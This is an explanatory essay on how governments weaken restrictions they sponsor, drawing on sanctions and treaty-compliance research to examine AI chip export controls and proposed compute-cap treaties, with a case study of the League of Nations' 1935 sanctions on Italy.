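# When governments weaken their own restrictions, and how to detect non-compliance with controls on AI compute and development

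## What counts as sabotage by a sponsor, and how AI controls are measured

Sanctions, embargoes, export controls and arms treaties are all restrictions. Governments use them to stop other states, companies or people from doing things such as selling oil, testing a warhead or importing a machine tool. A restriction's sponsor is the government or organisation that proposes, leads or enforces it. A signatory is a party that formally accepts it, and the target is the state, firm or activity that the sponsor wants to constrain. These roles can overlap, as in an arms treaty between two rivals, where each is a sponsor, a signatory and a target.

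Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap how much computation anyone may put into a model. Such restrictions can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a government bans sales of an advanced chip to a rival state, and a year later several thousand of the chips are running there. The rival may have got round the ban itself, for example through front companies its agencies set up abroad, or through its firms renting remote access to chips they cannot import. This is evasion by the target, and it is not always illegal. The National Law Review (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that extended chip controls from physical shipments to rented capacity in foreign data centres. Before that rule, a Chinese company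 could legally rent American chips in a third country.

The chips may instead have come through private smugglers, without either government knowing. A distributor sells chips to a shell company, which resells them, and each seller takes a margin.

A secret breach by a signatory is different because it requires a prior commitment. If the rival had signed a treaty capping its chips, it might put a few thousand of them in an undeclared data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, placing it inside a power plant, or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

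A ban may fail because its sponsor did not want it to work. Sabotage by a sponsor, or deliberate weakening, means that a government proposes or signs a restriction and chooses not to make it as effective as it could, while letting others believe it is trying. It can draft the restriction weakly, by leaving out the one commodity the target cannot do without or by setting a limit too high to matter. It can enforce the restriction weakly, by leaving inspectors' posts empty or fining offenders less than they earned. It can also break the restriction in secret, such as by supplying the target. Weak drafting is the easiest of these to see because the text is usually public, but it is the hardest to condemn because a weak text may be the only one that anyone would sign.

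An announced change of policy does not count as sabotage, even if it is unwise. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published the change in the official gazette and concealed nothing about the new policy.

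A sponsor that will not enforce controls is hard to distinguish from one that cannot. An understaffed agency misses shipments, closes cases late and accepts paperwork it should question, so from outside its record looks much like that of an agency ordered to ignore violations. Budgets do not settle the question, because governments choose them. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the funding of the US government's AI standards centre at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Funding that low could reflect indifference, a dispute over spending or a wish for the centre to find little.

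Departments within a sponsoring government may also disagree, with one wanting a restriction to be effective and another wanting the trade it would limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had earlier voiced with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over AI chip restrictions. To infer bad intent from poor results, an analyst therefore needs further evidence, such as a record that officials knew of a gap, had a remedy available and rejected it.

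### Why AI controls act on chips

Developers of AI models need data, algorithms and compute, or processing capacity. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy in seconds and send across borders without customs inspection. Compute comes from hardware that somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and 10,000 of Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard for comparison, draw about 10 megawatts.

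Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Because there are so few plants, inspectors could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the coming years.

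The concentration also makes a restriction easy to loosen, because a sponsor with authority over a few suppliers can change the flow of chips to a whole country by issuing a few licences. The argument covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which are far more widely distributed, to break an agreement.

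### Counting computation and counting chips

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. Analysts state the size of a training run as its total FLOP. They state the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up because the abbreviations look alike. The link between them is:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds

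The undated *Computing Power Glossary* gives the H100 a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, sixteen of them would perform about 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates that 16 H100s need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Real training runs do not keep chips at full speed. At 40% of top speed, a reasonable working assumption, reaching 10²² FLOP would take about two and a half weeks.

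US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. Each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so doubling MacTOPS gives the speed that manufacturers print on a datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with less precise numbers. For example, a chip that does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP at both bit lengths.

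The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Analysts usually round the speed to 990 and get 15,840. The rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's is 3.3 times that threshold. The rule also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

Because many kinds of chip are in use, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. The US rule of November 2026 provides an example. It requires a licence for chips that are going to a foreign data centre if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP:

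12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

That many chips would draw about three-quarters of a megawatt. Running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect how well a cluster trains a model.

### What exists and what is only proposed

As of December 2026, no treaty limits compute. The binding rules are national, and the US chip controls are the most important of them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Developers of these models have extra duties, but the Act does not forbid anyone to train them.

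The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence" as the Trump administration has called it since September. The dialogue is due to cover methods of testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, but none of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* limits compute.

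Companies have taken some steps voluntarily. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits for all developers, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki gave no figure.

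The compute limits come from draft treaties and policy plans by researchers and campaigners. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, four of which would ban training outright above a stated level of compute. One of the four is by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The third column below is again based on the assumption that chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

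| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days | Training monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 325 | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,250 | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 325,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 325,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The lowest limit would have forbidden that training run, while the highest would have allowed one more than 300 times as large. Inspectors would have to look for a few hundred chips under the lowest limit and a complex that draws about 325 megawatts under the highest.

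These plans would cap more than total FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would also forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would forbid speeds above 10²⁰. A computer running at the lower cap would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at the higher cap would need less than four months. The two plans therefore set the same limit on training, but Aguirre's permits a computer ten times as fast. Scher and colleagues would separately ban post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. This ban applies to models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, which developers could otherwise keep improving.

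Any fixed compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues describe their limits as apparently safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and their treaty would let its technical staff adjust them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that limits on training compute will need continual adjustment and that regulators will eventually have to test what models can do as well. It also cites Puri's work on how simply lowering the limits would disrupt a good deal of harmless academic and business computing. A sponsor that wants a treaty to become ineffective therefore need only block each revision.

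### The three jobs of a compute agreement

Wherever the limit is set, an agreement has to keep every large group of chips under some form of control. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this task into three parts.

- Keep new chips inside the system. Inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to a monitored data centre, and governments deny transfers to anywhere else.
- Find existing chips outside it. Parties declare what they own when they join, and the search is for whatever they left out.
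- Stop monitored chips from being misused. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work show whether a known data centre is training something forbidden.

The jobs depend on one another. If the tracking of new chips works, the parties have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts, but if some new chips escape tracking, they have to keep searching. Two of the jobs also have a crude last resort, since governments can halt production at the few plants that matter or cut the power to a monitored site, but they can't shut down a data centre they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

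They acknowledge that their analysis assumes somebody carries out the measures properly, and they leave open how the United States and China could each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is trying to hide something and ask how others could detect it. Neither paper deals with a government that can search but would rather not find anything.

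## Why a government may not want its own restriction to succeed

A restriction that works usually has drawbacks for the government that imposes it. The country's firms lose sales, a rival may retaliate, or a useful neighbour may collapse. If the government expects these drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, it has a reason to under-enforce the restriction, which means applying it less strictly than it could and than the text requires. Political scientists have offered several explanations for under-enforcement, and some think deliberate defiance is rare.

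### The cost to the sponsor's own firms

Most research on the effectiveness of sanctions looks for the conditions under which they succeed. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, ask when a sponsor is willing to enforce them against its own firms. They treat the decision as a game in the mathematical sense, where each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. The sponsor's dilemma develops as follows:

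1. The sponsor bans its firms from trading with the target.
2. Each firm compares the profit from continuing to trade with the penalty it expects. If it expects no penalty, it carries on, and the target loses little.
3. If the sponsor does enforce the ban, its firms leave the market. Competitors from countries without a ban take their customers and may keep them after the sanctions end.
4. The sponsor can foresee both outcomes, so it has to choose between a ban that fails and a ban that costs its firms market share.

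Bapat and Kwon conclude that sponsors of sanctions often have a reason not to enforce them. By the same reasoning, enforcement should be weakest where foreign competitors are ready to step in. A large share of the target's market should give the sponsor more power to hurt the target, but also give the sponsor's firms more to lose. A sponsor with a small share loses little by enforcing, but the target can easily buy elsewhere.

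Fishing agreements fit this account fairly well. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that countries complied badly for decades with agreements under eleven international fisheries commissions. Rich countries were often the main violators, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. They saw little reason to hold their own fishermen to rules that other countries' fleets would probably ignore. Matters improved when coastal states gained 200-mile exclusive economic zones, which made enforcement much easier.

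Governments sometimes weaken their own restrictions for reasons other than commercial loss. Fear of war, for example, helped keep oil off the League of Nations' list of sanctions against Italy in 1935.

### What a good compliance record leaves open

Governments generally keep the treaties they sign, even with little enforcement, but they also tend to avoid treaties they would keep breaking. Downs and colleagues therefore doubt that this compliance is as encouraging as it sounds. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts, finds no more than in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

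Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves countries from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. If one cheats on the treaty, the other raises its own tariff for a set number of periods. A 5% tariff cut needs only two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper cuts fail because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the example, but the pattern should hold wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

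Some Cold War arms agreements were shallow, in that both governments could comply by doing roughly what they had already planned. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had started. SALT II, the treaty from the second round, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70% by 1985. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made much deeper cuts. Downs and colleagues accept these as possible counterexamples, though they point out that the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline no longer existed.

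*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) describes a statistical version of the same problem. A treaty constrains if signing it changes what a government does, and it screens if it only attracts governments that would have behaved well anyway. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Healthy people will mostly refuse it, so comparing those who take it with those who don't reveals little about whether the drug works.

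Her case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. This gap of 50 percentage points may overstate the effect of signing, because the share of eventual signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% starting about four years before they signed. The Fund also encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

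The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier controlled for measurable differences between countries that signed and those that didn't, such as economic growth and use of the Fund's credit. She estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. When von Stein also corrected for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, the estimate fell to about 13 points. She concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

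Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen for governments that are likely to comply and constrain them after they join. A government that expects to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has a reputation to protect if it is later tempted to cheat. Even good behaviour before signing might be an effect of the treaty, if governments improve their conduct because they intend to join.

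Simmons and Hopkins also objected to the statistics. Von Stein's model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted which countries had signed, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. Most of the drop from 27 to 13 points came from a different way of controlling for the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed the correction for unmeasured differences but kept the rest of her model, the estimate rose by only about four points.

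They then paired between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories that had behaved similarly over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1. Pairing controls only for what researchers can measure, so the two groups could still have differed in political will.

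Judging by the exchange, signing has a real effect, but it is poorly measured and well below the 50 points that the raw comparison suggests. Someone judging a restriction should therefore compare what the signatories do with what they had planned to do before signing. If governments capped training runs at a level that none of their developers had intended to reach, every developer would comply without changing its plans.

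### Confusion and incapacity

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes (1993) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same high compliance rates. As Downs and colleagues describe their work, most non-compliance comes from ambiguous treaty language, limited government capacity, or social and economic changes that governments cannot control. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Punishment may do more harm than the violation did, and it may alienate a government whose support the others will need later.

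When a restriction fails, the main alternative to sabotage is that the government misunderstood the rule or lacked the means to follow it, and an analyst who ignores this will see bad faith in nearly every failure. A customs agency may misread a badly written rule, and a poor country may sign a treaty that it lacks the staff to carry out.

Misunderstandings do not explain every violation. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, yet a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%, which is unlikely to have been a misunderstanding. In trade, few governments claimed that the European Community had subsidised exports of wheat flour and pasta because it misunderstood what its partners expected. Downs and colleagues attribute most violations of world trade rules to domestic interest groups and the political rewards for protecting them.

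The history of oil pollution from tankers partly supports each side of the dispute. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, so that tankers would no longer carry ballast water in tanks that had held oil. Port officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the new tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. The new rule was easier to check, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but it also carried a heavy penalty.

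A restriction's sponsor may deliberately choose ambiguous wording or a small budget for the agency that enforces it. If the sponsor has turned down clearer wording or more staff, incapacity is no longer an alternative to intent as an explanation for the restriction's weakness.

### Restrictions for an audience at home

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues complain in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that researchers still cannot convincingly explain why governments use sanctions. One common suggestion is that some sanctions are symbolic. Voters, legislators or allies demand a response to an invasion or a coup, and a ban satisfies them at less expense than sending an army. The government gets most of the credit when it announces the ban. Stricter enforcement earns it little more, because few voters will ever look at customs records.

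If governments adopt some restrictions mainly to satisfy a domestic audience, we would expect those symbolic restrictions to combine severe language with generous exemptions and few prosecutions, and to be announced when public anger is highest. But almost every restriction pleases somebody at home, including those that work, so domestic approval is weak evidence that a restriction is symbolic. A symbolic restriction is also not necessarily sabotage, since a government that openly describes a ban as a protest has not misled anyone about its purpose.

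### What sponsors fear from success

Fear of success is a government's worry that its own restriction would work and have effects it does not want. A government may fear more than one kind of effect.

- War. A target may decide to fight once a restriction cuts off something it cannot do without. A sponsor that wants to avoid war will then leave out the measures most likely to succeed.
- Collapse of the target. A government may want its neighbour to change policy and still dread the refugees, civil war or stray weapons that could follow if the neighbour's state broke down.
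- Lost sales. A few firms and their workers bear most of this loss and have good reason to lobby against it, while the security gain is spread thinly over the whole population.
- A lost ally or partner. Closing a gap may require action against a friendly country that trades with the target. Britain's reluctance to confront South Africa over oil reaching Rhodesia is an example.
- Being bound itself. A sponsor may want to keep the option of doing later what it now forbids others to do.

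Downs and colleagues find the last of these fears in trade policy. Political leaders know that domestic industries will reward them handsomely for protection in a recession or when foreign competitors make a technical breakthrough, but they don't know when that will happen. So even without planning a particular violation, they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it matters. Leaders who favour free trade may also resist heavy penalties, because they expect to face the same pressure one day.

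### A worked example

Suppose a government bans sales of an advanced machine to a rival. The numbers here are invented, and each unit represents $10 million a year or a benefit the government values equally. Stopping every sale would be worth 80 to the government in security and would cost its firms 40 in profit. The rival might retaliate, which would do 400 in damage. The chance of retaliation is 2% if the ban stops half the sales and 10% if it stops all of them.

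| | No enforcement | Half the sales stopped | All the sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political credit at home | +10 | +30 | +30 |
| Security gain | 0 | +40 | +80 |
| Firms' lost profit | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 0 | −8 | −40 |
| Cost of inspectors | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Partial enforcement is worth twice as much to the government as full enforcement. Full enforcement is still better than no ban, which is worth nothing to it, so the government can sincerely support the ban and also prefer to see it only partly enforced. It would enforce the ban fully only if it believed the chance of retaliation under full enforcement was below 5%.

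The choice also depends on secrecy. If the press revealed that the government was letting half the machines through, the government might lose all of its political credit, which is worth 30. Partial enforcement would then be worth 10, less than full enforcement. With these numbers, a government would enforce the ban properly from the start if it thought the probability of exposure was above two-thirds.

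Another government might stop only half the sales because inspectors are expensive, even if full enforcement would be no more likely to provoke retaliation than partial enforcement. Suppose the risk of retaliation stays at 2% however strictly it enforces the ban, but enough inspectors to stop every sale would cost 40. Full enforcement would then be worth 22, and partial enforcement would still be worth 40. The two governments look identical from outside, since half the machines get through in each case, but the extra inspectors needed to stop the remaining sales would cost 8 for the government that fears retaliation and 38 for the other.

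### Four tests of intent

To tell these two governments apart, an analyst has to look at how officials made their decisions. It helps to ask whether the sponsor knew of the gap, whether it refused an easy remedy, who gained, and whether its conduct changed after the gap was exposed.

Evidence that a government knew of violations includes inspectors' warnings, intelligence reports and officials' answers to questions from legislators. Downs and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Kaufman, who argues that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty. American officials knew of some violations and suspected others, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. Evidence that officials knew of a violation therefore does not show that they were able to act on it. Nor can ignorance be inferred from a lack of written warnings, because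 officials who would rather not know about a problem can avoid asking.

A government's refusal to fix a gap is stronger evidence, particularly when officials already knew of the gap. If an agency could have closed it with a form, a phone call or a few more inspectors, a general shortage of money does not explain why it stayed open. The analyst still has to show that the remedy would have worked and had little downside for the people who rejected it. In the worked example, inspectors cost only 8 more, but retaliation adds an expected cost of 32, which would not appear in any agency's budget. The refusal alone does not show which cost the sponsor feared. Officials may also have honestly doubted that the remedy was legal or effective, or one department may have vetoed it over the objections of the rest of the government.

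An analyst can look for a motive by asking who gained. Useful evidence includes export earnings, lobbying records and the later careers of the officials responsible. On its own, this is the weakest of the tests, because smugglers and exporters profit just as much from an accidental lapse in enforcement as from a deliberate one. It also misses some motives. For example, a government that under-enforces a ban to avoid a war may leave no profits to trace.

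Exposure works as a test because it makes a gap politically harder to leave open. If a sponsor tightens enforcement within weeks of a newspaper report, using powers and staff it already had, then it could probably have done so earlier. But an honest agency that first learned of the gap from the newspaper would react in the same way, so the analyst also needs evidence of what officials knew beforehand. A sponsor that changes nothing may lack the means, or it may fear an effective restriction more than embarrassment. The change also has to last, since enforcement may fade once the press stops watching. Similarly, in von Stein's data, countries were less likely to restrict payments in the year they signed Article VIII than in later years, probably because the Fund generally refused to let a country sign while its restrictions were still in place.

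## Reading the text for what it leaves out: oil for Italy in 1935 and the AI agreements of 2026

The text of a restriction is usually public before there is any enforcement to examine, so an analyst can start there. The most important omissions to look for are an item the target needs, a party that could supply it, a right to inspect, and a penalty for a breach. Governments often have to give up one of these to reach any agreement, so an analyst can tell from an omission where a restriction is weak, but not why.

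### What the League of Nations banned

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to keep the peace. If a member went to war illegally, the League's Covenant required the other members to respond with an immediate "severance of all trade or financial relations".

The sanctions that took effect on 18 November were much narrower. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, an Oxford working paper from 1997, members would no longer sell Italy arms, lend money to its government or firms, or buy its goods, apart from gold and silver. They also stopped exporting certain articles useful in war. *Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions in the Second Italo-Abyssinian War* (Indra, 2024) lists horses, rubber and tin among them.

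The League's ban on exports to Italy applied only to goods that came mainly from League members, which gave the League a reason to leave out oil and coal. The United States, which had never joined, produced two-thirds of the world's oil, and Germany, which had left, supplied much of Italy's coal.

On 2 November members discussed Proposal 4A, which would have added coal, oil, pig iron and steel to the sanctions. They put off the decision until January 1936 and then dropped the proposal, saying it would probably not work. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them.

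Italian ships could also still use the Suez Canal, which Britain controlled and which was the short route from Italy to East Africa. According to the historian Esmonde Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, the Admiralty believed that closing the canal to Italy would by itself force the country to submit.

The League could not compel its members to take part in the sanctions, or punish Albania, Austria, Chile, Hungary, Paraguay, El Salvador, Switzerland and Venezuela for opposing them. Almost every other member did what the League had asked, yet Ristuccia finds that the sanctions had little or no effect on the war. High compliance was compatible with undemanding requirements, as in the orchestra example from Downs and colleagues.

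### Why Britain and France held back

The Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll whose results came out in June 1935, showed strong British support for the League. An election was due that autumn, and *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) reports that the cabinet expected a crushing defeat if it failed to impose sanctions. The cabinet successfully took over the opposition Labour Party's policy of supporting the League, but Britain's senior politicians, diplomats and military officers wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy, which an oil embargo might have provoked.

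The French government, which had an informal military alliance with Italy, instead feared losing Italian help against Germany. Britain valued that help too, and the three countries had formed a common front at Stresa that April. According to Robertson, Samuel Hoare, the British Foreign Secretary, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, also worried that Mussolini's fall would lead to chaos and a communist victory in Italy. Successful sanctions could therefore have led to war, the loss of an ally or collapse in Italy.

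Official policy was to apply pressure in stages. A limited embargo would spare the countries imposing it unnecessary hardship and give Italy time to reconsider, and League members could add tougher measures if the embargo failed. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have exhausted Italy's foreign currency in roughly a year. That seemed soon enough, because most observers expected a long war. Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, similarly finds that members thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of success. They hoped to uphold the Covenant and push Italy towards a negotiated settlement, but Ethiopian resistance collapsed too early. Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began.

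Meanwhile, Hoare and Laval agreed their own plan for a settlement in Paris in December 1935. It would have given Italy parts of Tigray in the north and the Ogaden in the south-east, and exclusive economic rights over much of southern Ethiopia. Ethiopia would have received a strip of land leading to the Red Sea port of Assab. French newspapers published the terms within days, and the British reaction was furious. Hoare resigned on 18 December, and Eden replaced him.

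The plan would have rewarded the invasion that the sanctions were supposed to punish. Italy had little reason to make concessions while the sanctions' two leading sponsors were offering it so much territory. This weakens a possible defence of the plan, that sanctions were always meant to produce a negotiated settlement and that this was one.

### Would oil have decided the war?

Many writers have thought that oil sanctions would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia. Francis Walters, a former League official, wrote in 1952 that the Italians were fighting with planes, tanks and lorries, and would have had to retreat without oil. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out within a week. The story comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, and Indra cautions that nobody knows how seriously Mussolini meant it.

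The League asked a committee of experts to study the question from 3 to 12 February 1936. They reached five conclusions:

- Even if every country joined, an embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective.
- An embargo by the states taking part in the sanctions would work if the United States limited its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935.
- Without American restraint, an embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.
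- The embargo would be stronger if it also covered industrial alcohol and benzol, which could replace some petrol.
- A ban on transporting oil to Italy would have the same limitations as a ban on selling it.

The last conclusion reflected the size of Italy's merchant fleet. The Ashburton Guardian's *The Oil Sanctions* (1936) reported that a sub-committee on transport thought Italian tankers could carry at least 1.75 million tons of oil from the United States, and estimated Italy's normal needs at 1.1 million tons or more. The sub-committee saw more promise in stopping sales of tankers to countries outside the embargo.

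The committee also estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in stock by December 1935, while its forces in East Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. At that rate, the stocks would have lasted the army about two to three years if it had first claim on them, which makes Mussolini's "week" very hard to believe. An oil embargo could still have hurt Italian industry and so weakened the government's willingness to continue.

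Ristuccia tested that possibility by estimating what would have happened if all League members had stopped selling Italy coal and crude oil from 18 November 1935 until the following summer.

Ristuccia concludes that Italy would have got through a coal embargo. It would have needed about 11 million tonnes from November to June, and railway stocks, Italian mines and German exports would have provided 8.6 million, leaving a gap of 22%. But industry and transport needed only 6.4 million tonnes, and most of the remainder was for heating. Cutting that remainder by a third would have reduced the gap to 0.9 million tonnes. The government could have narrowed it further by reducing output of textiles and building materials, or by buying more coal from Germany. Mussolini had already halted new building in August.

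For crude oil, he used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how Italian demand responded to prices, wages and industrial output. He then compared expected demand in spring 1936 with various levels of American supply. The experts had said that American exports should stay at their "normal" level, but "normal" could mean the average month or the highest month on record, which was nearly six times the average.

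| American crude oil reaching Italy each month | Effect on Italian industry from March 1936 |
|---|---|
| 11,415 tonnes, the highest monthly figure before the sanctions | Output falls by 28% |
| 11,415 tonnes, and Italy doubles the price of oil relative to wages | Output holds up, with a slight dip in May |
| About 2,000 tonnes, the average before the sanctions | Output falls by 80% |

One undefined word therefore made the difference between an embargo that Italy could have absorbed and one that would have crippled its factories. The exact figures are less reliable. The method predicts demand of 31,656 tonnes in May and none in June, which no real economy would produce. It also leaves out refined products, although Italy bought most of its fuel in that form. Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes of crude in 1935, whereas an industrial census of 1937–38 recorded that its transport sector alone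 used 2.4 million tonnes of fuel other than petrol. Ristuccia acknowledges that an embargo on refined products needs separate research.

American companies showed little sign of restraint, and Strang reports that their oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. The shipments started from a low level. Ristuccia's trade figures show that the United States supplied at most 12% of Italy's petrol imports and 19% of its fuel oil imports in any month in the year to June 1935. Romania and the Soviet Union, both League members, were important suppliers, but the rise in American shipments suggests that American companies would have replaced them if they had stopped selling. Italian oil prices rose by about 41% between June and November 1935, partly because traders expected an embargo, and this made the market even more attractive. Felice Guarneri, an Italian trade minister, recalled that all the large oil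 companies in Italy had promised to keep delivering even if the League banned sales.

None of this was illegal, because there was no oil embargo to break. The economist Charles Kindleberger later wrote as if there had been one. American neutrality law also prevented President Roosevelt from imposing his own oil embargo. Strang sees this as a limit on what the League could do, whatever its members wanted. Indra likewise stresses that the League was a forum of governments with separate interests and no power to enforce a joint decision. The historian Aram Mattioli, whose work Indra reviews, argues instead that the League dragged out its decisions and never intended to protect Ethiopia.

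Ristuccia takes a position between these two. He finds that the League could not have stopped Italy with oil sanctions alone, but suspects, in what he calls a personal opinion, that Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join if they had wanted to. For that to happen, Congress would have had to change the law quickly, at a time when many Americans wanted nothing to do with European conflicts. An oil embargo would probably have had more effect than its opponents claimed, but not the decisive effect that Walters described.

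### Applying the four tests to Britain and France

The two governments clearly knew about the gap. The British cabinet approved oil sanctions in principle on 9 October 1935, more than five weeks before the weaker sanctions took effect.

Whether governments refused an easy remedy depends on the measure. Oil sanctions required American help, so governments may have failed to impose them because they couldn't make them work. Closing the Suez Canal did not require that help, and Ristuccia thinks it was probably the one non-military measure that could have changed the campaign. But Britain might have had to stop Italian ships by force, and a convention of 1888 guaranteed passage to ships of every country even in wartime. Closing the canal was easy only for a government willing to risk war, so Britain's refusal is good evidence that it feared war.

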